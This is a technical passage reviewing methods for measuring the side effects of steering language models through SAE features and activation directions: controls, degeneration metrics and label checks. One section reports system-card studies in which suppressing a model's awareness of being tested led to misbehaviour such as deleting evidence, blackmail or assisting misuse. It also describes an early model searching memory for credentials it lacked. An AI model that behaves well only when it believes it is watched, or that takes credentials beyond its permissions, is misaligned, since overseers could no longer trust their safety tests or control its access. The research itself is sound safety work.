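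The unlearning experiment is the best evidence that the search doesn't produce false differences. It used 400 ratings per hypothesis, compared with 120 for distillation, which made it the most sensitive of the three tests, yet it found no differences on Persona. On BOLD, the changed model left more blanks and gave vaguer or less accurate completions. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, and a search with Persona alone would have missed the damage.

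A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. If GPT-5 writes that the edited model is more formal and more dishonest, the hypothesis can pass on formality alone. The final themes are not given a separate statistical test either. An important claim, such as greater dishonesty, therefore needs its own test on new prompts.

The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the rater. An average of 29 hypotheses about knowledge editing passed with Qwen3, 17 with GPT-5 nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The TruthfulQA experiment used at least 20 sampled answers per prompt, and a test that treats these as independent may give p-values that are too small.

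### Applying the search to a feature edit

The study did not test the method on SAE edits. It should work on them in principle, since it needs only two sets of answers, but the method would need some changes.

Unless the researcher excludes the intended effect, most hypotheses would describe it instead of side effects. For the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-5 would probably write for group after group that the edited model mentions the tower. The pipeline already includes a list of themes from earlier hypotheses and an instruction to propose different ones, so the researcher could put the tower on that list from the start. If the edit is strong enough to cause degeneration, the hypotheses would mostly describe repetition, so the researcher has to choose a strength that avoids this before looking for side effects.

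The prompts should include some close to the feature's concept and many far from it. Testing a hypothesis with 200 ratings takes 100 prompts if each model answers each prompt once, and writing the hypothesis takes about 20 more prompts. The 50 questions about Paris in the earlier specification would be too few to test as a separate group. Running the same test on two sets of unedited answers would show how many hypotheses pass by chance.

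Cost is not a serious obstacle. Writing and testing a hypothesis cost about $0.09 in fees, so 200 hypotheses for one edit would cost about $18. Generating the answers takes more work, since the team produced 16,000 to 82,000 of them for each combination of edit and prompt collection.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

To learn whether side effects follow a pattern, Ong and colleagues measured them on a fixed list of 67 behaviours, including asking for clarification, writing minimal code changes, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

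The team steered with differences in means, like AxBench's DiffMean, rather than with SAE features, and computed each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. The team tested each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

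For steered behaviour $i$, measured behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the ratings $s$ as the strength $\alpha$ changed. Its slope is

$$\hat{\beta}_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

where the sums run over all strengths and answers. The average slope over prompts, $M_{ij}$, is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. For example, if the rating for giving examples rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.6 as the strength goes from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope is 20. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives back the total change of 0.8 points.

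A slope can miss an effect that goes in the same direction whether a feature is turned up or down. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that turning a feature for AI disclaimers either up or down made disclaimers rarer, so the feature's slope could be close to zero. Ong and colleagues found little curvature, but they checked only pairs that already had a significant slope.

After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 33% of pairs had a significant link in the smaller Gemma model, 49% in the larger one and 50% in Qwen. That is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths, and steering along random directions produced almost none. The largest effect in the smaller Gemma model was 1.09 points, when steering it to explain its policies more clearly made it give far more unsolicited suggestions.

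One shift, between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Steering that makes a model offer more examples also tends to make it take more initiative, build up its explanations more carefully, and give less punchy answers. The shift involves more than length, since differences in answer length explain at most 19% of the variation. About half of the significant links remain mostly intact once this shift is removed, so a measure of elaboration would be a useful first test but would not replace the others.

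#### Effects that reverse

Steering towards behaviour A can increase behaviour B even when steering towards B decreases A. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these reversals also appeared when the team analysed each half of the prompts separately.

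This explains part of the failure of a popular shortcut, which is to compare the directions themselves. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it must predict the same effect of A on B as of B on A. It predicts poorly even where the signs agree. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Low similarity to the refusal direction also did not guarantee that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

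### Forecasting which way a behaviour will move

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. For the measured behaviour, they train a linear probe $r_j$, which estimates the judge's rating from the model's activity four or five layers after the edit. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activity at that later layer from the activity at the edited layer. The forecast is

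$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

so it first estimates what the steering direction becomes at the later layer, then checks whether the result points towards behaviour $j$. Training takes 1,300 to 2,000 rated answers from the unsteered model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a behaviour's side effects without using any data on that behaviour's effects. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

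| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the matrix $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Best possible score given measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full forecast scores higher than cosine similarity but far below the best possible score. The test also favoured the forecast, because the scores cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well, and the team tuned one setting using the measured side effects of other behaviours. With that setting fixed instead of tuned, the forecast scored between 0.27 and 0.35.

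The forecast is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity did nearly as well on its own top tenth, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be chance. The forecast's top tenth included only about a fifth of the largest side effects.

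The average change in each behaviour when the team steered other behaviours was a better predictor of the size of a side effect. Some behaviours, such as taking initiative, seem to change no matter which behaviour is steered. Identifying them requires many steered answers, however, so the average isn't a true forecast for a new model.

All these results depend on the judge's ratings. A second judge model's ratings closely matched the first's, but one person's blind ratings of 15 behaviours met the team's standard of agreement with the judge for only four, including harmful-intent detection and empathy. For the others, the matrix may partly reflect how the judge rates answers.

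### Duan's measures for SAE features

Duan studied SAE features directly, but measured changes in logits and later features, not in generated text. The study tested 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan edited each feature at a strength of 1 while the model processed Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and others were chosen at random.

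Stability measures whether the edit pushes the logits the same way in every passage. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in all the logits on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ the average change over $n$ passages. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

If a model had only two logits and an edit changed them by $(1, 0)$ in one passage and $(0, 1)$ in another, the average change would be $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and the stability would be 0.71. Two identical changes would give a stability of 1. The changes $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ would also give 1, although the second reverses the first, because this version ignores the sign. Duan also calculates a signed version, without the absolute value, which gives 0 for that pair. The signed version is more relevant for someone who wants an edit to have a predictable effect.

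Spread measures how much the edit disturbs other features. Duan counts the features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, takes the average count $C$ over passages, and divides it by the average length $E$ of the logit change:

$$\tilde{C} = \frac{C}{E + \varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An edit that moves 12 later features and changes the logits by 4 has a spread of 3. Because of the division, an edit can get a better score by changing the logits more, even if it disturbs just as many features. A disturbed feature is not always a side effect either, since a feature for Paris ought to respond when the model starts writing about the Eiffel Tower.

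### Predicting stability and spread

Duan then tried to predict these measures from statistics that don't require an edit. These statistics include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours, how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, and how its direction would change the logits if it passed straight to the model's final matrix. The main set of statistics left out how strongly the feature activates. The table shows Spearman correlations between predictions and measurements for features not used to fit the predictor.

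| Model | Stability | Signed stability | Number of later features moved | The same number, from activation frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The predictions were clearly better than chance in most cases, but no statistic worked best in all of them. Similarity to neighbouring directions was the strongest predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on the logits was the strongest predictor of moved features in Pythia and Llama. A researcher therefore can't take a rule such as "avoid features with close neighbours" from one model to another.

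#### Screening new features

A more practical test is whether the predictions help someone choose features. Duan trained a predictor on some of the features, used it to pick a "clean" group and a "messy" group from the remaining features, and measured both groups on new passages. A clean feature should have high stability and low spread. The table gives the results for the main predictor in each model.

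| Model | Features per group | Stability, clean / messy | p-value | Spread, clean / messy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 0.000004 | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.00000001 | 0.682 / 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.0001 |

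Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its result for spread is borderline because it passes a Benjamini–Hochberg correction but not the stricter Holm correction. In Pythia, the clean features were more stable but also changed the logits more. The most convincing result for spread is in Llama, where the clean features had 26% less spread with no difference in the size of the effect. However, this advantage was not significant in a larger SAE for the same model.

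Gemma's results are weak throughout. The clean features had only 4% less spread than the messy ones, and their stability was lower, though the lower stability could be chance. Their signed stability was 0.096. Even equally large changes in completely unrelated directions across 256 passages would each have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.06$ with their average, so the edits in Gemma had very little consistent effect to predict.

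Part of the reason may be that the edit was weak. If the residual stream vectors in Duan's passages had a length of about 772, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in the same Gemma model, adding a vector of length 1 would change them by only about 0.1% of their length. Edits that visibly change the text are often hundreds of times larger. The edits also had little effect across GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, where the average KL divergence between the next-token distributions was below 0.01 nats in every group.

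Predictions for such small edits may fail at the strengths people use for steering. Duan tested this only in GPT-2. At a strength of 2, the clean features were still more stable but no longer had an advantage in spread.

### What each forecast leaves to measure

| | Ong and colleagues | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tested | Difference-in-means directions | Single SAE features |
| What the method predicts | Which named behaviours will increase or decrease | How consistent the logit change will be, and how far it will spread to later features |
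| What it needs first | About 1,300 to 2,000 rated answers from the unsteered model | Measured edits to other features in the same model |
| What it leaves to measure | The size of each change, and any behaviour not on the list | Every change in the text, including the intended one |

The forecasts could complement each other. Someone choosing between several features for the Eiffel Tower could use Duan's method to drop those likely to act inconsistently. Training the predictor would require editing a few hundred other features first, but each edit needs only short passages and no generated text.

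Ong and colleagues' formula works with any direction, so the chosen feature's direction could replace $v_i$. No one has yet tested whether the formula works as well for SAE features. Even if it does, it would miss most of the largest side effects, so it makes sense to test behaviours with high predicted effects early but still test the rest.

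## Separating the feature's effect from general disturbance

Text may change after a feature edit because the edit was large, rather than because of the concept in the feature's label. A large change to the residual stream in any direction gives the later layers activity unlike what they received in training, which can change the text. That may be why editing O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature sometimes did more damage than editing their refusal feature.

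Five controls help to separate the two causes. The first three in the table are matched controls.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Adds a vector of the same size in a random direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Unrelated feature | Makes an edit of the same size to a feature with a different label | Any feature direction has the effect |
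| Matched feature set | Edits an equal number of other features, with similar overlap and the same total size | Editing any such set has the effect |
| Opposite sign | Subtracts the feature direction instead of adding it | Only the size of the push matters |
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the search for a feature after randomly reassigning the labels on the example texts | The search would have found an equally good feature by chance |

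Shuffling labels tests only how the researcher found the feature, so it can't replace a control for the edit itself.

Comparing an edit with its opposite can mislead, because turning a feature up and turning it down can have the same effect for different reasons. Anthropic gives an example in its system card (a report on how it tested the model) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it lacked. The team replayed the session while steering with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Turning the feature down made the model continue the task by ordinary means, while turning it up made the model call the task unsafe and refuse. Both edits reduced the credential search, so a researcher who counted only searches might have attributed the drop to general disturbance.

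### Matching the size of the disturbance

Two numbers describe how far an edit moves a residual stream vector from $x$ to $x'$. The norm ratio compares their lengths, and the cosine compares their directions:

$$\rho = \frac{\|x'\|}{\|x\|}, \qquad \cos(x, x') = \frac{x \cdot x'}{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}$$

Suppose $x = (4, 0, 0)$ and every edit adds a vector of length 3.

| Edit | Vector added | Result | Norm ratio | Cosine |
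|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature under test | $(0, 3, 0)$ | $(4, 3, 0)$ | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Control A | $(0, 0, 3)$ | $(4, 0, 3)$ | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Control B | $(3, 0, 0)$ | $(7, 0, 0)$ | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Control A matches the feature on both numbers but points in a different direction, so a difference in the output must come from the direction. Control B has the right length but is a poor match because it stretches $x$ without turning it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to $x$, so it matches well whenever the feature direction also has little overlap with $x$.

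Measuring the norm ratio at each token is safer than calculating it from the average length of $x$. For Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's edit of length 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, the average length would give a norm ratio of 1.18 over the prompt, but the measured average ratio was 1.57. They attribute the gap to shorter vectors in the response, although they averaged the ratio over the prompt. A more likely cause is that a few very long vectors raise the average length, while most tokens have much shorter ones.

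### Why a random direction is not neutral

Pushing a model along a random direction can also damage its outputs. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen by 1,000 along 50 random directions, 8.5% of the answers degenerated and the rest of the text became more repetitive. Researchers who compare a feature edit only with the unedited model would mistake this general damage for an effect of the feature.

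A random direction can also be too weak a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a single feature reduced the variety of words to 27% of normal, while changes of the same size in random directions left it at 90%. This may be because later layers respond strongly to the directions the model uses, and a random direction changes many of those only slightly. If so, most features would have a larger effect than a random direction, and that larger effect would be little evidence that a particular feature's label is correct.

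Random SAE features are therefore a stricter control than random directions. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering refusal, uses this control. It needs several random features, because any one of them might have an unusually large or small effect. The probability that a feature chosen in advance has a larger effect than all $K$ random ones by luck is $1/(K+1)$. With ten random features this is about 9%, and lowering it to 5% takes 19, however many prompts the researcher uses.

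General disturbance also depends on the strength of the edit. Ong and colleagues kept their edits within a range that caused no degeneration. In that range, random directions changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. If they measured the random directions with the same fitted slopes, this figure could miss damage that is equally large at positive and negative strengths. Still, it suggests that general disturbance is a smaller problem for moderate edits.

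### The steering grid

Researchers typically check a feature label by steering that one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as a single cell in a grid that combines different steering strengths with three kinds of edit: steering one feature, several features together, and random directions of matched size.

Each row shows how the effect changes with strength. Comparing rows shows whether several features together do something that one feature cannot. For a fair comparison, the cells must match in norm ratio and cosine, which usually means choosing different strengths.

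They tried the grid on small chat models' habit of answering open-ended questions about themselves with a narrow vocabulary. Qwen answered each of 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts 100 times. At least one of eight words, such as "consciousness" or "existence", appeared in 82% of answers to the introspective prompts and 0.3% of answers to the practical ones.

The pair then looked for SAE features that were more active in the introspective answers containing these words. As a shuffled-label control, they randomly reassigned the answers to groups 200 times. The largest difference in average activation between the philosophical and practical answers was 31.55 with the real groups. With shuffled groups, it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Shuffling individual answers ignores that each prompt has 100 answers, but this can't explain such a large gap.

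### Detecting broken text

An edit that damages the text can change almost any score, so the grid needs a reliable test for degeneration. The initial test used three common rules, counting an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated one word at least six times in a row, or repeated one character at least 21 times in a row.

These rules miss text that repeats whole phrases. For example, "the soup is hot and the soup is hot and the soup is hot" passes all three. The pair added two signals that catch it:

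- **Word variety** starts from the number of different words in an answer divided by the total number. The soup text has 5 different words out of 14, which gives 0.36. The average for the edited answers is then divided by the average for unedited answers to the same prompts. If the unedited average is 0.64, word variety is 0.56, or 56% of normal.
- **The share of intact answers** counts those that repeat no sequence of five words and have at least 0.60 different words per word of text. The soup text fails both tests.

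When the two researchers amplified three features together in Qwen and gave it practical prompts, the three rules flagged 0% of the answers. But none of the answers were intact, and word variety was 35% of normal.

Word variety alone can miss degenerate answers. Suppressing a different set of three features made 54% of the answers degenerate by the three rules, while word variety rose to 117% of normal. Researchers should therefore report both measures. Longer texts repeat more words, so it also helps to compare the same number of words from each answer. The pair chose the 0.60 threshold by inspecting outputs and have not yet checked it against human ratings.

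Another common signal is how improbable the edited text is under the unedited model. For an answer of $T$ tokens, this is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the unedited model's probability. A high value can reveal strange text, but a low value doesn't mean the text is good, because repetition is easy to predict. One edit made Qwen write fragments of a disclaimer separated by commas (", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings"), and the NLL was only 1.3 times normal. Another edit produced partly readable philosophical answers, and the NLL was 6.8 times normal. A limit on NLL would keep the first and reject the second.

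This happened in the pair's search for features that switch the model into a different but coherent style. They set the criterion in advance, using the three degeneration rules and a limit on NLL, and applied it to 50 Qwen features. Only the feature that produced the comma-separated fragments passed, so the search can't show how common such switches are.

### A disclaimer feature with a second voice

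The best-studied row of the grid is the sweep of Qwen's AI-disclaimer feature. Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was pushed up or down. Any large push might disrupt disclaimers, so the two researchers looked at what replaced them.

At a steering strength of +500, Qwen answered "Are you sentient?" by describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this contemplative voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Turning down a Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label produced a second voice, in which the model began speaking as "we".

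The table shows text quality alongside the disclaimer rate. Each Qwen row covers 96 answers to eight prompts, and each Gemma row covers 36 answers to three prompts.

| Model | Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety | Intact answers | Flagged by the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| | −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% | 0% |
| | 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% | 0% |
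| | +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| | +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Gemma | −400 | 2.8% | 0.36 | 0% | 13.9% |
| | −200 | 61.1% | 0.98 | 88.9% | 0% |
| | 0 | 97.2% | 1.00 | Not reported | 0% |
| | +200 | 97.2% | 0.89 | 44.4% | 0% |
| | +400 | 55.6% | 0.51 | 0% | 13.9% |

In Qwen, the edit that produced the new voice also damaged the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases. The edit clearly changed the style, but much of the drop in disclaimers may come from this damage.

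The Gemma result is much cleaner. At −200, every answer used the "we" voice, compared with 5.6% without an edit, and the text was about as varied as usual. At +200, no answer used that voice, so the size of the edit alone can't explain it.

Two details weaken the result. The disclaimer was still present in 61% of the answers at −200, so the new voice appeared alongside it more often than it replaced it. The pair also don't report how often random directions make Gemma say "we", which would show whether the voice is specific to this feature. The result shows that a feature can have a second coherent effect, but three prompts are too few to show how widely this feature has one.

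For another Qwen feature, labeled as being about metaphysical questions, the change in output was pure breakdown. Philosophical words appeared in 49% of the unedited answers but in only 1.4% of the answers at +1,000, and 89% of the answers at that strength were degenerate. The drop is therefore not good evidence that the feature suppresses philosophy at high strength.

### Suppressing three features at once

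For the joint row of the grid, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. The size of a joint edit depends on how much the directions overlap. For three directions of length one,

$$\|\hat d_1 + \hat d_2 + \hat d_3\| = \sqrt{3 + 2(\cos_{12} + \cos_{13} + \cos_{23})}$$

The pairwise cosines between the three unit-length feature directions were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has length 1.91. Setting all three features to a strength of 500 therefore moves the residual stream by about 955, and the fair comparison is with a single feature at a strength of about 1,000.

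Comparing the three features together with a single feature at the same strength would greatly exaggerate the benefit of combining them. At +500, the three features together put philosophical words into 32 of 36 answers to practical prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe. The philosophy feature alone did so in none of 45 answers at +500, but in 25 of 45 at +1,000. Most of the combination's apparent advantage therefore came from the larger push. Further experiments would be needed to determine how much each feature contributed to the rest.

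#### The placeholder text

When the three features were suppressed together at −500, recipes kept their layout but contained invented words and codes, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and "Vc. 100+". Suppressing any one feature alone at the same strength left the practical answers intact.

The pair counted this placeholder text with a pattern that matches either two or more bracketed codes, such as "(CCL)", or "Vc." followed by a number. They compared the joint edit with edits using one feature, random directions, or five other sets of three features. The features in these sets were active on practical prompts but had no particular link to philosophical answers. Each set closely matched the original set in total length and had similarly low overlap.

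| Edit | Size | Norm ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Word variety | Flagged by the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 955 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 0.56 | 4.2% |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.65 | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.65 | 8.5% |
| Five other feature sets | 943 to 964 | Not reported | Not reported | 0 of 360 (0%) | 0.30 to 1.17 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

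The 95% interval for the joint edit is 4.8% to 18.7%, well above the upper limits of 0.54% for random directions and 1.1% for the other feature sets. Reading the flagged answers strengthens the contrast, because all seven from the joint edit contained real placeholder text, while the six from random directions included ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)".

Under the three rules, all five other feature sets had more degenerate answers than the joint edit, so the controls don't show that it does more damage overall. The joint edit differs in the kind of damage it does.

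Even that conclusion depends on the pattern. The pair evidently wrote it after seeing outputs from the joint edit, since it includes "Vc.", a string that appeared there. Edits to the other sets might each cause a different kind of failure, which a pattern designed for the joint edit would miss. A fairer test would have people sort outputs from all the edits by type of damage, without knowing which edit produced them.

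The small set of prompts is a bigger limitation. All the edits used the same six prompts. The seven flagged answers came from three of them: four from the soup recipe, two from the tyre-changing instructions, and one from an introspective question. On the recipe alone, the joint edit produced placeholder text in 4 of 12 answers, compared with 2 of 400 for random directions. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

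The interval of 4.8% to 18.7% treats the 72 answers as independent. With the six prompts as the independent units, the average is still 9.7%, but its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the rough 95% interval includes zero. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about prompts in general, although its evidence about the soup recipe is strong.

#### Gemma and Llama

The pair repeated the comparison on two other models, counting degenerate answers to practical prompts. In Gemma, amplifying three features together made 21 of 36 answers degenerate, compared with 2 of 120 for random directions of about the same size. When they suppressed the three features together, degenerate answers were no more common than with random directions.

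The Llama test is especially useful because its SAE was trained on the chat model being steered. The other two SAEs were trained on base models, the versions before chat training.

| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Strength | Degenerate answers | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | −10 each | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature | −10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature | −17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions | −17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

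Editing one feature at strength −17.9, which matches the size of the joint edit of three features at −10 each, reduces word variety as much as the joint edit does. The difference in degenerate answers could be chance. The joint edit seems to have a distinct effect only when the single feature is also set to −10, which makes the single edit smaller. Random directions of the matched size do far less damage, so in this case the damage depended on using feature directions but not on combining three of them.

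### Random features in system cards

Anthropic has used similar controls to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a safety test could make it look safer than it is. One way to check is to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such a test on 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The unedited model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of its responses mentioned that it might be in a test.

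The team then suppressed ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", along with four directions computed from contrasting prompts. All 14 edits made the model mention testing less often, and some led to misbehaviour in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Edits using ten random SAE features of the same length reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour. In a separate test with longer conversations, the strongest effects were also well outside the range for random features.

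This is good evidence that the size of the edit alone did not cause the misbehaviour. The sizes match less closely for the four computed directions, because the team did not give them the same length as the SAE features. Anthropic also acknowledges that an edit might have weakened the model's reasoning, or that a direction might mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. Comparison with random features can't rule out the second possibility.

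The results were weaker for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness at 0.25 times the average length of the residual stream, roughly the highest strength that caused almost no degeneration. In simulated conversations, misbehaviour rose modestly, but random SAE features had a similar, weaker effect. On tests of deception and flattery, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions did. In a blackmail scenario, some of the chosen directions slightly increased misbehaviour, while random features did not. Without the random features for comparison, the team could easily have attributed all of these changes to evaluation awareness.

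Removing broken outputs can also make a comparison unfair. For Sonnet 4.5, the team excluded transcripts that a classifier identified as degenerate. If one edit breaks more transcripts than another, the remaining answers may come from different scenarios. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua notes that some points in the Opus 4.5 results have fewer than 100 observations and wonders whether the missing outputs were incoherent. Reporting the number of exclusions for every edit, including the controls, would answer this.

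Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with directions computed from contrasting prompts rather than with SAE features. The control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The team applied both kinds of direction at 0.1 times the typical activation length, across all layers. Suppressing the directions for evaluation awareness made the model more willing to assist with misuse, while the controls had smaller or non-significant effects. Because the controls were built in the same way as the tested directions, this result rules out the possibility that any contrast between two sentences would have worked as well. The equivalent control for an SAE feature is another feature from the same SAE, matched in size and in how often it is active.

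## Checking a feature's label against its effect

A matched control can show that an edit's effect depends on its direction, but not that the feature's label describes that direction correctly. Most labels are based on texts that activate the feature, so they are hypotheses about when the feature is active rather than how it affects the output.

### Why activation doesn't settle the effect

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and its two entries are equal in every text a researcher collects, such as $(1, 1)$ in one text and $(3, 3)$ in another. The logit for "coffee" is 1 in the first text and 3 in the second. It could depend on either entry, and the researcher can't tell which by collecting more texts like these. If the researcher adds 2 to the first entry alone, the logit rises by 2 if it depends on that entry and stays the same if it depends on the other.

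*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves a general version of this. Ordinary texts show how the output responds to the combinations of activity that occur in them, but an edit can move the activity in some other direction. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test ranked the features for this task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero made almost no difference, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter as large. The team picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

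A feature's label needs two tests, one of when the feature is active and one of how it affects the output. For the first, the researcher runs the unedited model on texts with and without the labeled concept and compares the feature's activation. For the second, the researcher changes the feature and measures whether the concept becomes more or less common in the output. This second test needs a range of prompts because steering effects can vary between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes this variation and adds that the effects sometimes go against the intended direction.

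Testing a feature's label requires turning the feature both up and down. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small artificial network in which an SAE feature matched a known concept but pointed in the opposite direction. Turning the feature up pushed the output into a range that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. A researcher who only turned the feature up would have wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

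### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature direction would promote most if it were fed directly into the model's final matrix, a shortcut called the logit lens.

The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens it promotes. The team takes 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and collects the most activating token from each. If $T$ is this collection,

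$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

so a feature with 40 of its 50 activating tokens on the list scores 0.8.

For the output score, the team runs the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong push along the feature. Each time, they find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary,

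$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{unedited}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and the edit moves the best listed token from rank 200 and probability 0.001 to rank 1 and probability 0.6. Then $P$ rises from 0.0008 to 0.5994, and the output score is about 0.6. The rank hardly matters in practice, because a token with a probability of 1% can't rank lower than 100th in a vocabulary of perhaps 250,000. An output score of 0.01 therefore means the edit raised the best listed token to a probability of about 1%.

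In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it did nothing at low strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

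Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly follows or accompanies the one they responded to. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

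A feature can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. For example, a feature that is active on "Paris" and promotes "France" would have an input score of 0. Neither the input score nor the output score uses the feature's label, so a high output score shows that the feature promotes the tokens on its list, whether or not the label mentions them.

### What filtering gains

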